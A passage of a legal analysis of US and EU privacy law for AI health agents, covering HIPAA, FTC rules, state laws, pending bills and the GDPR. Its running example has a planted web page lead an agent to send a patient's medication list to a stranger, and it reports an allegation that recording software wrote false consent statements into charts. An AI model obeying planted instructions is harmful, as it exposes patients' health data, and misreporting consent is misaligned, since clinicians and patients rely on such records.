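A hospital therefore has some freedom to decide how long its vendor keeps a recording after the doctor signs the final note. Deleting recordings early reduces the amount of data that could leak, but Morgan Lewis warns that deleting the underlying data could raise questions about an organisation's duty to preserve evidence for litigation, especially if it has told patients something different about how long it keeps that data.

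Patients have a right to a copy of their designated record set. Whether that set includes a transcript depends largely on whether the hospital uses the transcript, even in part, to make decisions about the patient. Holland & Hart says an AI-written note is probably part of the set if the hospital saves it in the chart and uses it to make decisions about care or payment. Drafts that nobody saves or relies on are typically not part of it.

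A Washington court considered a related question under state law in *Raphael v. Mantei*. A patient asked for the recording of a telehealth visit in which her doctor had discussed failed attempts to find her a rheumatologist and then withdrawn as her doctor. The clinic had recorded the visit with DAX, a service that drafts notes for doctors to edit. On 7 August 2026, the judge ruled that Washington's health information law exempted the recording from disclosure because the clinic used it for an "administrative purpose", according to Henry's *Patients don’t have right to ambient AI recordings, court says*. The American Medical Association, which published the article, had supported the clinic in a brief comparing such recordings to dictation and handwritten notes.

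The comparison is reasonable when a doctor uses a recording only to write a note and then relies on the note. But it comes from a trial court's decision about a state exemption, and HIPAA's definition of the record set depends on whether the hospital uses the record to make decisions. A practical argument for access is that if the software leaves something out and the doctor doesn't notice, the recording may be the patient's best evidence that the note is wrong. Patients can ask a hospital to correct its records, but the hospital can refuse if it decides the records are accurate and complete.

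The portal conversation in version A is more likely to belong to the record set than the recording in *Raphael*. If a nurse reads the patient's messages and brings the appointment forward because of the depression, the hospital has used the transcript to make a decision about the patient. The same could be true of an agent memory entry that changes how the agent prioritises the patient's next message. The hospital would then need to be able to retrieve these records when the patient asks for a copy.

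When the contract ends, the vendor must return or destroy all the PHI it holds for the hospital, if feasible. HHS's sample wording covers PHI "in any form", which would include agent memory, search indexes and backups. Another version of the wording lets the vendor keep what it needs for its own management or legal responsibilities, as long as it keeps protecting that information and returns or destroys it when it no longer needs it. If destruction isn't feasible, perhaps because old backups contain several customers' data, the vendor must keep protecting the PHI and use it only for the purposes that make destruction infeasible.

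These clauses apply when the contract ends, which may be years after a conversation. A hospital that wants its vendor to delete recordings after 30 days needs a separate term for that. It also needs to specify what happens to any model trained on PHI, because deleting the training transcripts would not remove passages the model had memorised. A model that can reproduce those passages may still contain PHI.

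### Psychotherapy notes and substance-use records

HIPAA gives most health information the same protection, however sensitive it is. The Privacy Rule has no special category for HIV status, for example. Many states protect HIV and mental health information more strictly, and a hospital has to follow a state law that gives the patient greater protection.

The Congressional Research Service points out an exception for psychotherapy notes, in which a mental health professional documents or analyses what was said in a counselling session. The professional must keep these notes apart from the rest of the medical record. Medication details, session times, test results and summaries of diagnosis or progress do not count as psychotherapy notes. Holland & Hart conclude that entering psychotherapy notes into an AI tool without the patient's authorisation is probably unlawful, even with a business associate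 agreement.

Few AI conversations will qualify for this protection. The patient's message about feeling depressed does not, because no therapist recorded it in separate notes. A detailed account of a therapy session that a recording tool puts in the main chart does not qualify either, even if a therapist's private notes on the same session would have. It is less clear whether a transcript that the therapist keeps separately counts as notes "recorded" by the professional. Mental health staff at Kaiser, a large health system, have called for more safeguards on an AI tool that records appointments, according to CapRadio's *Your medical provider might be recording your mental health care visits* (2026).

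Some records about alcohol and drug treatment come under a separate federal regulation, 42 CFR Part 2. It covers programmes that present themselves as offering diagnosis, treatment or referral for substance-use disorders, and it protects even the fact that someone enrolled. Programmes usually need written consent to disclose these records, but they can share them with an AI vendor without it if the contract includes additional terms binding the vendor to Part 2. According to Bond, Schoeneck & King, programmes must keep counselling notes separate and obtain specific consent to use or disclose them.

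If a patient tells a hospital's general portal agent about drinking too much, that conversation is not necessarily a Part 2 record. But if the agent can search an addiction clinic's files as well as the general chart, it may copy information protected by Part 2 into an ordinary conversation. The vendor would need to track where that information came from, since different rules may apply to two sentences in the same answer.

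### Security duties for agents

HIPAA's Security Rule requires hospitals and their business associates to assess the risks to electronic PHI, control who can access it and record activity in the systems that hold it. Morgan Lewis reports that Paula Stannard, HHS's head of HIPAA enforcement, said in April 2026 that the rule should apply to AI the same way it applies to any other technology.

A hospital's risk analysis has to be accurate and thorough. For an agent, this means finding out where conversations go, which tools can send information outside the hospital, and how each step could fail. The key risks Stannard's office named are data leakage, data poisoning (corrupting the data a model learns from) and exposure of PHI without a business associate agreement. A thorough analysis should also include prompt injection, such as the planted web page in version A, which is an obvious threat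 even though the office did not list it. The office has also said it will take action against organisations that identify risks but don't produce a detailed plan to manage them.

Access control means giving each person or program only the access it should have. An agent that answers one patient does not need permission to open every chart in the hospital, even if a single account with full access would be easier to set up. The rule also requires a unique identifier for each user. If the agent opens all charts under one shared account, the hospital may be unable to tell which patient or employee made a particular request.

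Audit logs can help a hospital reconstruct what happened. The rule requires some way to record and examine system activity, but does not specify a format for AI agents. A useful log would show who made the request, which records the agent opened and what it sent through each tool. In version A, it could show that the agent fetched the medication list immediately after reading the web page and then sent a message to an unfamiliar address. A log this detailed would contain PHI, so it would need protection too.

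In January 2025, HHS proposed a major revision of the Security Rule that would address AI explicitly. CCSB's *HIPAA Update* (2026) says the proposal treats electronic PHI in AI training data, prediction models and algorithms as protected. Hospitals and their vendors would have to keep a written inventory of AI software that handles PHI and monitor it for vulnerabilities. The inventory would be useful because a hospital cannot assess an agent if it doesn't know a department is using it.

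This revision is still a proposal, though several websites describe it as final. HHS had planned to finish it in May 2026 but has moved the date to July 2027, according to Alston & Bird's *HHS Office for Civil Rights Delays Final HIPAA Security Rule Until 2027* (2026). Another law firm, Davis Wright Tremaine, expects HHS to adopt only some of the proposals and notes that HHS now lists the project under "long term actions." The existing Security Rule still applies to AI agents.

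### Lawsuits over recorded visits

Patients cannot sue a hospital directly under HIPAA, so lawsuits over AI recordings rely on other laws, particularly state laws on recording private conversations. HIPAA does not generally require a hospital to get separate consent before recording a visit to prepare a clinical note, but California requires everyone in a confidential conversation to agree to a recording. A hospital could have a sound agreement with its vendor and still break California law by recording a patient without consent.

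Jose Saucedo made this kind of claim against Sharp HealthCare in San Diego in late November 2025. Becker's Hospital Review's *Patient sues Sharp HealthCare over ambient AI use* reports that he accuses a Sharp clinic of using Abridge to record his July appointment without his consent. He says he found out when he read his notes. The lawsuit alleges that the recording went to Abridge's servers, where employees could review it (KPBS, 2025). It also alleges that the software added statements to charts saying that patients had consented when they had not. If so, a consent statement in an AI-written note would be poor evidence that anyone asked the patient.

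Saucedo wants the court to let him represent other patients. The complaint cites damages of $5,000 per violation under California law, according to the syndicated report on ArcaMax. At that rate, 10,000 unlawful recordings could in theory lead to a $50 million award. Sharp declined to comment. Holland & Knight (2026) listed the case among recent class actions in May 2026, and no ruling on its merits appears to have been reported since.

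Other patients have brought similar cases. TechTarget reports that a proposed class action filed in federal court on 8 April 2026 accuses Sutter Health and MemorialCare, two California health systems, of using Abridge without consent. According to Alston & Bird, the claims rest on California's wiretapping and medical confidentiality laws and the Federal Wiretap Act. The federal claim may be harder to win, because federal law generally allows a recording if one participant agrees, and the doctor presumably did. In November, *Wiretapping class action targets AI in the doctor's office* (O'Brien, 2026) reported on a case under Pennsylvania's wiretapping law involving Abridge, Allegheny Health Network and Highmark Health.

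Hospitals can argue that a recording tool is like a dictation device and that the vendor is only helping the doctor take notes. Patients can reply that a dictation device does not send their words to a company that may want to use them. In other wiretapping cases, federal courts in California have disagreed about whether a software vendor counts as an outside listener merely because it can use a conversation for its own purposes. If courts decide that it does in hospital cases, a contract that lets the vendor train on recordings could make a hospital's defence harder, even if the vendor never trains on them.

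## US rules for consumer health agents outside HIPAA

Once a patient's records reach a consumer agent, the duties of the company that runs it come mostly from consumer protection law and state statutes. The United States has no general private-sector privacy law setting out what the company may collect, keep or share. The FTC, the main federal consumer protection agency, can act if the company misleads people about their data, and it enforces the Health Breach Notification Rule. Some states go further, and a few give patients rights that HIPAA does not.

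### How a privacy promise becomes enforceable

Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. It does not mention privacy, but a company that breaks a privacy promise may have deceived its customers. Privacy + Security Academy's *FTC Privacy Enforcement in 2026 and Beyond* (2026), a training presentation, defines deception as a statement or omission about a material fact that is likely to mislead reasonable consumers and affect their choice of product. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead.

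Suppose a company tells users that it deletes their hospital records within 30 days after they disconnect the hospital, but its search index keeps passages from those records for a year. A reasonable user would probably think "deletes" included the index, and someone with HIV might have chosen another product if they had known. The FTC could bring a deception case even if no outsider saw the records.

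The FTC made a similar argument on 29 July 2026, when it joined Utah and California in suing Hims & Hers, a telehealth company that sells prescription drugs by subscription. The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2026) quotes the company's description of its service as "100% online, private, and secure", but alleges that the company gave Meta and Snap lists of certain customers and that tracking code on its website reported what visitors did there. Morgan Lewis' *FTC and state enforcement action highlights expanding privacy risks for digital health* (2026) points out that such code is riskier on intake and checkout pages, which can reveal the condition a person wants to treat. A page where someone types to a health agent would carry much the same risk. Hims & Hers called the claims "baseless", according to Fierce Healthcare's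 *FTC sues Hims & Hers over data privacy, billing practices*.

A company can make promises about data in advertisements and on sign-up screens as well as in its privacy policy. Promises might also appear in an AI agent's chat, because people ask the agent what it does with their data. If it wrongly answers that it keeps nothing, the FTC could argue that the company made a false statement through its product. No court seems to have decided whether that argument is valid.

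A company can change its promises, but it risks FTC action if it applies weaker terms to data it has already collected. In 2004 the FTC accused Gateway Learning, which sold reading products for children, of doing this without telling customers. In July, OpenAI decided to let ChatGPT use health information outside its dedicated space. That decision would raise the same problem only if it applied to information people had shared under the earlier promise and OpenAI had not properly told them or asked their permission.

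A deception claim is less useful against a company that promises very little. The FTC would then have to show that the practice was unfair, meaning that it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. Privacy + Security Academy notes that Republican commissioners tend to use unfairness more sparingly, and all the current commissioners are Republican appointees. A first violation of Section 5 usually carries no civil penalty. The FTC typically obtains an order, often lasting 20 years, and can seek penalties if the company later violates it.

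### Who the Health Breach Notification Rule binds

The Health Breach Notification Rule lets the FTC seek penalties for a first violation. In 2021 the maximum was $43,792 per violation per day, and inflation adjustments have since raised it above $50,000. The Rule requires companies to report breaches but does not limit what they collect or how long they keep it.

Congress ordered the Rule in 2009, after noticing that companies offering people personal copies of their health records were outside HIPAA. The Rule mainly binds a "vendor of personal health records". *Health Breach Notification Rule* (2024), the FTC notice that amended the Rule, shows that this term covers many ordinary apps. Whether the term covers an AI agent depends on four conditions.

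The product must relate more than tangentially to health. A supermarket's app is not a health product just because it may reveal that a customer buys pregnancy tests.

It must also hold identifiable health information that a healthcare provider, health plan, employer or clearinghouse has created or received. Information that users type about themselves can qualify, because the FTC counts any company that furnishes "health care services or supplies" as a provider. Since 2024 the Rule has expressly included online services that track symptoms, medications, diagnoses or mental health, or that provide other health-related tools. The maker of a depression app is therefore a provider, and what users type becomes covered information when the company receives it.

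The product must have the technical capacity to draw information from multiple sources, but only one source has to supply health information. The FTC's *On Breaches by Health Apps and Other Connected Devices* (2021) gave the example of an app that takes blood sugar readings from the user and non-health information from elsewhere. The FTC has since withdrawn that statement, but the 2024 notice repeats the example, with dates from the phone's calendar as the other source. A product can meet this requirement even if the user never turns on the second source, because the requirement concerns what the product can do.

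Finally, the individual must manage, share and control the record, or someone else must do so primarily for them. A collection of records that a patient has assembled in an app would probably qualify. A hospital's chart would not, because the hospital keeps it mainly to run its own service.

The table applies these conditions to three consumer agents.

| Condition | Health agent with linked records | General chatbot asked about symptoms | General chatbot that remembers diagnoses |
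|---|---|---|---|
| More than tangentially about health | Yes | Doubtful, if health is one subject among many | Arguable, since it keeps track of health conditions |
| Identifiable health information from a provider or similar body | Yes, because hospitals created the records | Yes for an uploaded hospital letter; for typed symptoms, only if the company counts as a provider | The same |
| Capacity to draw on multiple sources | Yes | Usually, if it can connect to other apps | Usually |
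| Managed by or primarily for the individual | Probably | Unclear for an ordinary chat history | Probably, if the user can view and edit the memories |
| Does the Rule bind the company? | Very probably | Probably not | Uncertain |

General chatbots are hard to classify because the first two conditions overlap. If answering a question about chest pain is a "health-related service", the company is a provider and the typed symptoms are covered information. If health is only incidental to the product, the Rule does not apply. OpenAI would have trouble arguing that health is incidental to ChatGPT because it advertises the product's health features. A company with a coding chatbot would have a much better argument, even if some users mention their migraines.

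Agent memory strengthens the case for applying the Rule because it collects scattered remarks into something like a record. An entry such as "takes HIV medication" resembles a line in a medication list. The company could reply that its memory feature saves recipes and travel plans in the same way, and that it did not design the feature to track illness. The Rule's wording gives some support to both arguments, and the FTC does not appear to have settled the matter.

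It is also unclear how much of a product the Rule covers. When OpenAI kept health chats in a separate space, the FTC could have treated that space as the personal health record. Now that linked records are available in every chat, the FTC could argue that the Rule covers all of ChatGPT, perhaps even for people who have never linked their records, because the test is what the product can do.

In September 2026, the FTC withdrew the 2021 statement, which had applied the Rule to most health apps. Johnson (2026), in *FTC rescinds policy requiring health apps to notify customers after a breach*, reported that the vote was unanimous, whereas the original statement had passed by three votes to two. Health apps must still report breaches because the 2024 Rule remains in force, though the headline could suggest otherwise. In its *Rescission of Policy Statement*, the FTC gave as one reason for the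 withdrawal that rulemaking had superseded the 2021 statement.

The Rule may still be vulnerable in court, because calling an app developer a healthcare provider stretches the ordinary meaning of the term. Judges used to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, but since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright*, they have decided the meaning for themselves.

### The FTC's health privacy orders

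The FTC began enforcing the Health Breach Notification Rule in 2010 but brought no case under it until 2023. The first was against GoodRx, which offers prescription discounts and telehealth. The FTC accused it of sending details of users' medications and health conditions to advertising platforms, including Facebook and Google, between 2017 and 2020. GoodRx had promised not to share such information and never notified its users. It paid a $1.5 million civil penalty. Three months later, the FTC brought a similar case against the maker of Premom, an ovulation-tracking app that had shared data with Google and the analytics company AppsFlyer. Premom's maker paid $100,000.

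Two other well-known orders were based on laws other than the Rule. In 2023 the online therapy company BetterHelp agreed to pay $7.8 million, mostly for refunds, after the FTC alleged that it had used clients' email addresses and answers to a mental health questionnaire for advertising. The FTC relied on Section 5 and cited, among other things, a HIPAA seal on BetterHelp's website that implied an outside body had checked its compliance. In 2024 Cerebral, a telehealth company, agreed to pay more than $7 million over its use of patient data and its cancellation practices. That case was based on Section 5 and laws on online subscriptions and addiction treatment services.

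The companies in these cases settled, so no judge ruled on the FTC's interpretation of the Rule. The orders still show what the FTC is likely to demand. GoodRx and BetterHelp, for instance, had to stop sharing health data for advertising and tell the recipients to delete what they had received. An AI company that put advertising trackers on its chat pages would be in a similar position. The orders are less helpful for predicting how the FTC would treat an agent that sends out a medication list because of planted text, since these companies chose to install the tracking code.

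The FTC does not appear to have brought a case under the Rule over an AI chatbot. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how they run chatbots that act as companions and how they use or share personal information from conversations. The orders were for a study, and the FTC did not accuse the companies of breaking the law.

### State laws

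Washington's My Health My Data Act, in force for most companies since March 2024, avoids much of the uncertainty in the federal Rule. It covers personal information that identifies a consumer's past, present or future physical or mental health, including information a company infers from other data. It applies regardless of how closely the product relates to health. If someone in Seattle mentions HIV medication while asking a general chatbot for dinner ideas, the Act seems to cover the message.

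Without consent, a company may collect this information only as far as it needs to provide what the consumer asked for. It needs separate consent to share the information for other purposes, and a signed authorisation to sell it. Consumers can demand that a company delete their data, and the company must pass the request on to its contractors and anyone else it shared the data with. It has up to six months to delete backup copies. For an agent, the request should cover memory entries and search indexes as well as the chat, provided the company can find them.

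Unlike the FTC Act and HIPAA, Washington's health data law lets consumers sue over violations, through the state's Consumer Protection Act. But they must show an injury to their "business or property", and a leaked diagnosis may cause mainly embarrassment or fear. Nevada's similar law does not let consumers sue.

California relies partly on an older law, the Confidentiality of Medical Information Act. The Act treats a business as a healthcare provider if it offers software designed to maintain medical information so that people can manage it, or to help diagnose or treat them. A consumer agent with linked hospital records probably fits that description. A general chatbot may not, because the software must be designed for one of these purposes. Patients can claim $1,000 each for a negligent release without proving harm, but California courts have required evidence that an unauthorised person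 viewed the information.

Utah has regulated mental health chatbots since May 2025. Its law covers generative AI products that hold conversations resembling confidential talks with a therapist, if the supplier presents them as able to help with mental health or a reasonable person would believe they can. Suppliers may not sell or share users' identifiable health information or messages, with some exceptions. One lets a supplier share this data with a contractor that the product needs to function. Both must then follow HIPAA's privacy and security rules as if they were a covered entity and its business associate, even if HIPAA does not otherwise apply to them.

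Newer state laws mostly govern how chatbots behave. Since January 2026, California has barred AI products from implying that a licensed health professional is giving the advice, and has required companion chatbots to have procedures for responding to suicidal users. These laws add little protection for stored conversations. In Illinois, Representative Mary Beth Canty proposed a broader measure on 31 May 2026, filing an amendment to turn an existing bill into the Illinois General Assembly's *Protect Health Data Privacy Act* (2026). New York's governor vetoed a health privacy bill in December 2025.

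### The bills in Congress

The Health Information Privacy Reform Act, S.3097, would create federal rules for health data outside HIPAA. The Senate health committee approved it 22–0 on 30 July 2026 and, according to the bill's official record (U.S. Senate, *Health Information Privacy Reform Act*, 2026), reported it to the full Senate on 4 August. The bill is not yet law.

The Petrie-Flom Center's *A New Bill Would Extend Health Privacy Law to Your Phone*, an analysis by the legal scholar Gary Hsuanyu Liu, explains that the bill's protections would depend on the type of information rather than who holds it. The bill would cover identifiable information about a person's health, care or payment for care, even if no doctor or insurer had received it. Symptoms typed into a chatbot would therefore be covered even if the company running it was not classed as a healthcare provider. People could see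 and correct their data, move it to another service, and have it deleted within 30 days. They could not sue, and stronger state laws would remain in force.

The committee substantially rewrote the bill. Alston & Bird's *HIPRA Advances Out of Senate HELP Committee* (2026) reports that the new version would stop companies from collecting, processing or keeping more health information than is reasonably necessary, with exceptions for purposes such as fraud prevention. Companies would need written authorisation to sell the information or use it for marketing. To de-identify it, they would have to meet at least HIPAA's expert determination standard, which suits conversations better than the safe harbour method does.

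The bill would leave most of the detail to HHS, which would have 18 months after enactment to write the main privacy, security and breach standards. HHS would also have to write binding rules on how the minimum necessary standard applies to AI. *The Senate Rewrote HIPRA* (Budhraja, 2026), a post for the health data company Sahha, quotes text that covers information used to "train, develop, validate, modify, or operate" a model. The word "operate" matters for agents because it would let HHS regulate what goes into the prompt of a product already in use.

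Budhraja concludes that none of the bill's privacy standards would bind companies on the day it became law. Liu also says the bill contains almost no rules, but he identifies a few direct limits. One would forbid companies to give health data to government agencies without a warrant, subpoena or similar legal process. Liu's reading seems better on that point, because the text Budhraja quotes for this limit prohibits the sharing outright, without mentioning future regulations.

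The committee also removed a requirement to warn people, before an app or device began generating wellness data about them, that HIPAA would not protect it. It deleted a similar requirement for companies to warn patients when receiving their hospital records through the right of access. The Senate HELP Committee's section-by-section summary, *S. 3097, Health Information Privacy Reform Act*, still describes the second warning because it follows the earlier version of the bill. The second deletion matters for consumer agents because a warning on the screen where patients link their records would reach them while they could still change their minds.

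A narrower proposal, the *Health and Location Data Protection Act of 2026*, would restrict sales of health data. Representative Mary Gay Scanlon introduced it in the House on 25 June 2026, and Senator Elizabeth Warren introduced a Senate bill of the same name on 13 July. The House bill would ban data brokers from selling or transferring health data, and ban anyone from selling or transferring it to them. Its definition of health data expressly includes prompts that reveal a search for health information or services. People could sue, and penalties could reach 15 per cent of the parent company's annual revenue.

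*Warren, Scanlon to Renew Fight To Block Greedy Data Brokers*, from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office, says the bill would also ban brokers from collecting the data, but the House text prohibits only selling, sharing and similar transfers. The text defines a data broker as a company that trades in data it did not collect directly from the people concerned. An AI company that sold its own users' prompts directly to an insurer might therefore escape the ban, unless the insurer qualified as a broker. The bill would do more to keep prompts out of the wider data market than to control what an AI company does with them.

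### Should HIPAA-like duties extend to consumer agents?

The main argument for extending these duties is that a diagnosis is equally sensitive wherever a company stores it. The FTC's power to act against deception works best when a company has made a clear promise, which gives cautious companies a reason to promise less. Breach reporting helps people only after something has gone wrong. Hospitals and insurers also object on commercial grounds. When the FTC reviewed its Rule in 2020, two insurance trade groups argued that organisations covered by HIPAA should not face stricter notification duties than their competitors.

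Rules copied from HIPAA could still fit consumer health agents poorly. An AI company allowed to use PHI for "operations," as hospitals are, might count much of its product development as operations. Liu also expects HHS to copy HIPAA's uniform level of protection because it has survived in court, which would give a step count the same default protection as a fertility log. He warns that new rules may not last. In June 2025, about a year after HHS issued a rule protecting reproductive health information, a federal judge in Texas struck it down.

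To apply special rules to health messages, a company that runs a general chatbot has to find them among billions of others, and a system that labels users' conversations "HIV" or "depression" creates a new sensitive record. Limits on retention and sharing that applied to every conversation would avoid this. They would cost companies more and cover many trivial messages, but they would also protect a diagnosis mentioned in a chat about dinner. For general-purpose agents, such limits seem a better starting point than HIPAA's categories.

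### Version B of the running example

In version B, the company is very probably a vendor of personal health records under the FTC's Rule, because its product combines linked hospital records with what the patient types. The patient's remark about feeling depressed since the spring is probably covered too, because the company received it and counts as a healthcare provider under the Rule.

The agent's ordinary work could break other laws even if no one attacks it. If the patient lives in Washington, the company can share what the clinic needs to book an appointment, but if the agent also enters "depression, HIV positive" as the reason for the visit, the company may have shared health data without the consent the state requires. A patient in California may be able to rely on that state's medical confidentiality law. Utah's chatbot law would probably not apply to an agent sold for general health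 questions unless people could reasonably think it was meant to treat their depression.

When the planted web page makes the agent send the medication list to a stranger, the FTC could compare what happened with the company's promises. A promise that the agent never sends health information without asking would be false. Even without such a promise, the FTC could argue that it was unfair to give the agent access to medical records without reasonable protection against a well-known attack. Patients cannot sue under Section 5 or the Rule, so those in states without a health data law would have to rely on the FTC, their state's attorney general or older claims such as negligence.

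## Health conversations as special-category data under the GDPR

In the EU, a message about HIV medication has the same basic protection whether a hospital or a chatbot company receives it. The GDPR applies to almost every organisation that handles information about identifiable people, including US companies that offer services to people in the EU. It prohibits organisations from processing special categories of data, including health data, unless an exception applies. Processing means almost anything done with data, including storing a message, sending it to a model and deleting it. A company that runs an AI agent therefore has to identify which parts of a conversation are health data and find an exception for them.

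### What counts as health data

Article 4(15) of the GDPR defines health data as personal data about someone's physical or mental health, including the healthcare they receive, that reveal their health status. According to the preamble, this covers past, present and future health, whatever the source of the information. A diagnosis that a patient types into a chatbot is therefore health data, just as it is in a doctor's letter. Article 9 prohibits the processing of health data, and of data revealing such things as ethnic origin or religious beliefs, unless one of ten exceptions applies.

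People often reveal a health problem without stating it. In 2022, the Court of Justice of the European Union held in C-184/20 that Article 9 covers data that reveal sensitive information indirectly. The case concerned a Lithuanian law that required the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests. An ethics commission published details online, including the names of spouses and partners, from which a reader can usually deduce a person's sexual orientation.

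C-252/21, decided in 2023, concerned Meta's practice of linking people's Facebook accounts to their activity on other websites and apps. The Court held that this activity can fall under Article 9 if, for example, someone registers or places an order on a site that relates to one of the special categories. This holds even if the information revealed is incorrect or Meta was not trying to obtain it. The Court added that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them at the time of collection, Article 9's prohibition applies to the whole set.

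The third case, C-21/23, is the closest to a conversation with an AI agent. A German pharmacist who traded as Lindenapotheke sold medicines through Amazon, and a competitor sued. In 2024 the Court held that a customer's name, delivery address and order together counted as health data, even for medicines sold without a prescription. The pharmacist could not be certain that the customer would take the medicine, but the Court held that a degree of probability was enough.

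These rulings make some messages easy to classify. "I was diagnosed with HIV six years ago" is health data. Questions about drugs are harder to classify. "Can I take this antidepressant with my HIV tablets?" implies that the user takes the tablets, much as ordering them would. "How do antidepressants work?" could come from a student, and a question is weaker evidence of illness than a purchase. The Court has not said how probable the inference must be. It would be safer for a company that stores such questions under a user's name to treat both as health data, particularly if other messages strengthen the inference.

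When a user asks a question for a friend, the question may be health data about the friend if the friend is identifiable. If the user writes "my friend has chlamydia" without naming the friend, the friend may not be identifiable, but the agent's memory software could mistakenly save "user has chlamydia". The Meta ruling suggests that this entry would be health data about the user even though it is false.

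Tone is the hardest of these examples to classify. If software analyses a user's voice or phrasing and stores "possible depression", the label is health data, whether or not the user is depressed. The position is less clear if the company keeps the text but never analyses its tone. A determined reader could probably infer something about mental health from any long conversation, so a rule based only on what a reader could infer would bring nearly every chat log under Article 9. Some emotions, such as annoyance at a late train, are not health conditions, but the Court has not set a clear minimum for what counts as health data.

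### Finding an exception and a legal basis

A company that processes health data needs both a legal basis under Article 6, which applies to all personal data, and an exception under Article 9. The EU Court of Justice confirmed this in C-667/21, a case about an employee's medical assessment. Article 6 lists six legal bases, including consent, performance of a contract, a public task and legitimate interests. A consumer company can often rely on its contract with the user for ordinary questions, because it has to process the question to answer it. Article 9 has no general exception for contracts, so the contract is not enough when a user asks about HIV medication.

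The healthcare exception suits a hospital's agent best. It covers diagnosis, treatment and the management of health services, if EU or national law provides for the processing or the patient has a contract with a health professional. Someone bound by professional secrecy must carry out the processing or be responsible for it. A hospital can use this exception when its portal agent checks a prescription, along with a suitable basis under Article 6, such as a public task. Member states may add conditions for health data.

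A consumer company cannot rely on this exception merely because its product gives good medical answers or it paid doctors to test the product, since neither makes a professional bound by secrecy responsible for the conversation. The exception might apply if the company ran a clinic whose doctors supervised the agent, but it would still be a poor fit for training a general model.

Another exception covers data that the person has "manifestly made public", which does not include a private chat. In the Meta case, the Court required a deliberate choice, made in full knowledge, to make information available to an unlimited number of people. A patient who shares a chat link with their sister has not made that choice, even if a search engine later indexes the page. A public post about living with HIV probably would qualify, but the company would still need an Article 6 basis to use it.

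Another exception covers processing needed to protect someone's life or other vital interests, but only when the person is physically or legally incapable of consenting. A hospital could rely on it to treat an unconscious patient. A suicidal user who is still typing may well be capable of consenting, so a company would struggle to justify routine monitoring on this basis. Explicit consent is therefore the remaining option for most health conversations with a consumer agent.

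### What valid consent would look like in a chat

Valid consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and for health data it must also be explicit. Typing a question that includes a diagnosis is not an express statement of consent. It shows that the person wants an answer, but not that they want the company to remember the diagnosis or train on it. Accepting general terms of service is not explicit consent either.

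A consumer agent might show this invented message before the first health question:

> To answer health questions, we need to process what you tell us about your health. Our model provider will process it for us in Ireland and the United States. You can withdraw your consent at any time in this chat or in Settings.
>
> [ ] Use my health information to answer my questions.
>
> [ ] Remember my health information in later chats.
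>
> [ ] Use my health conversations to train your models.

The boxes start empty because the Court ruled in Planet49 (2019) that a box ticked in advance is not valid consent. They are separate because someone may want an answer but not a permanent record. The full notice would have to include the company's name and how long it keeps the data. If the agent is going to send health information to an app or clinic, it could ask again just before doing so, when it can show exactly what it will send.

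The company must be able to prove that the user consented, and withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it. The company can refuse to answer health questions if the user leaves the first box empty, since it cannot answer them without processing them. It should not refuse just because the third box is empty, since training is not necessary to answer them.

General-purpose agents have trouble asking for consent before they process health data, because people may mention a diagnosis in the middle of a chat about holidays. Software that detects the diagnosis in order to ask for consent has already processed it. Asking all users at sign-up avoids this, but they may not yet know what they will want to discuss. A sensible compromise would be to ask at sign-up for consent to use health data to answer the user, and to leave memory and training off until the user turns them on.

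### Controllers and processors

The GDPR places most duties on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process data. A processor handles data on behalf of the controller and must follow the controller's documented instructions. When a hospital buys a portal agent, the hospital is normally the controller and the vendor is its processor. The vendor may hire a model provider as a further processor if the hospital authorises this and the vendor's contract with the provider imposes the same duties.

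The GDPR's controller and processor roles resemble those of a covered entity and a business associate under HIPAA, but they depend on the decisions each party makes, and relabeling them in a contract does not change them. If the vendor uses the hospital's transcripts to train a model that it will sell to others, the vendor becomes a controller for that training. It needs its own Article 6 basis and Article 9 exception, and the hospital needs grounds for sharing the data for that purpose.

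The company that runs a consumer agent is the controller, because it decides what the product remembers, which models it uses and how long it keeps chats. Its cloud host is normally a processor. A clinic that receives a booking becomes a separate controller of its own copy. Two organisations can be joint controllers for a step they both shape. In 2019 the Court found that the online clothing shop Fashion ID was jointly responsible with Facebook for collecting visitors' data through a "Like" button. A company that builds a partner's booking form into its agent could be in a similar position.

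The patient is not usually a controller, because the GDPR exempts purely personal or household activities. This exemption does not cover the company providing the agent.

### Other people in the conversation

Suppose the patient writes, "My partner Tom has HIV too. Should he avoid this antidepressant?" The patient can consent to the use of their own data but not Tom's. The company might rely on its legitimate interest in answering a reasonable question under Article 6, but no Article 9 exception clearly fits. On a strict reading, a consumer agent could not lawfully process this common kind of medical question.

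A chatbot company could cite C-136/17, where the Court held in 2019 that the prohibition applies to a search engine only within its "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". The Court did not expect Google to check every web page in advance. The company cannot know what users will type either, but it can decide whether to save Tom's name and diagnosis afterwards. The company's argument is therefore much stronger for using the message to produce one answer than for keeping it in agent memory or training on it. Hospitals have less difficulty, because doctors have long recorded family history as part of a patient's care.

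The GDPR also requires controllers to inform people whose data they obtain from somebody else, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. Slaughter and May's *Caught in the web* explains that a company taking data from websites must assess whether this exemption applies to each data set, rather than assume it covers them all. Writing to Tom might disclose the patient's conversation, and the company may not know who he is. A general notice about third parties and a short retention period would be more practical.

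### Opinion 28/2024 and later guidance

The main EU guidance on training AI models is Opinion 28/2024, which the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) adopted in December 2024 at the request of Ireland's data protection authority. The EDPB brings together the national data protection authorities. The opinion covers when a model is anonymous, when a company can rely on legitimate interests, and what happens if someone trained a model unlawfully.

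According to the EDPB, a model is not necessarily anonymous just because it stores parameters instead of text. Models can memorise passages from their training data. A model is anonymous only if there is an insignificant risk that someone could extract personal data about people in its training data, or obtain such data through ordinary questions. A company that claims its model is anonymous has to support the claim with evidence, which might include tests in which researchers try to recover training text.

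The EDPB applies a three-step test for legitimate interests. The company must have a lawful and clearly stated interest, the processing must be necessary for that interest, and people's rights must not outweigh it. People's reasonable expectations affect the last step. Someone who types about depression to a health agent may expect it to use the message for an answer, but may be surprised to learn that the message became training material.

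A hospital that uses a third party's model needs to assess whether the model was developed by processing personal data unlawfully. Alston & Bird's *EU regulators outline GDPR requirements for AI web scraping* (2026) cites the EDPB's warning that regulators can act against deployers who fail to do so. If the model is truly anonymous, that earlier processing should not make its later use unlawful under the GDPR.

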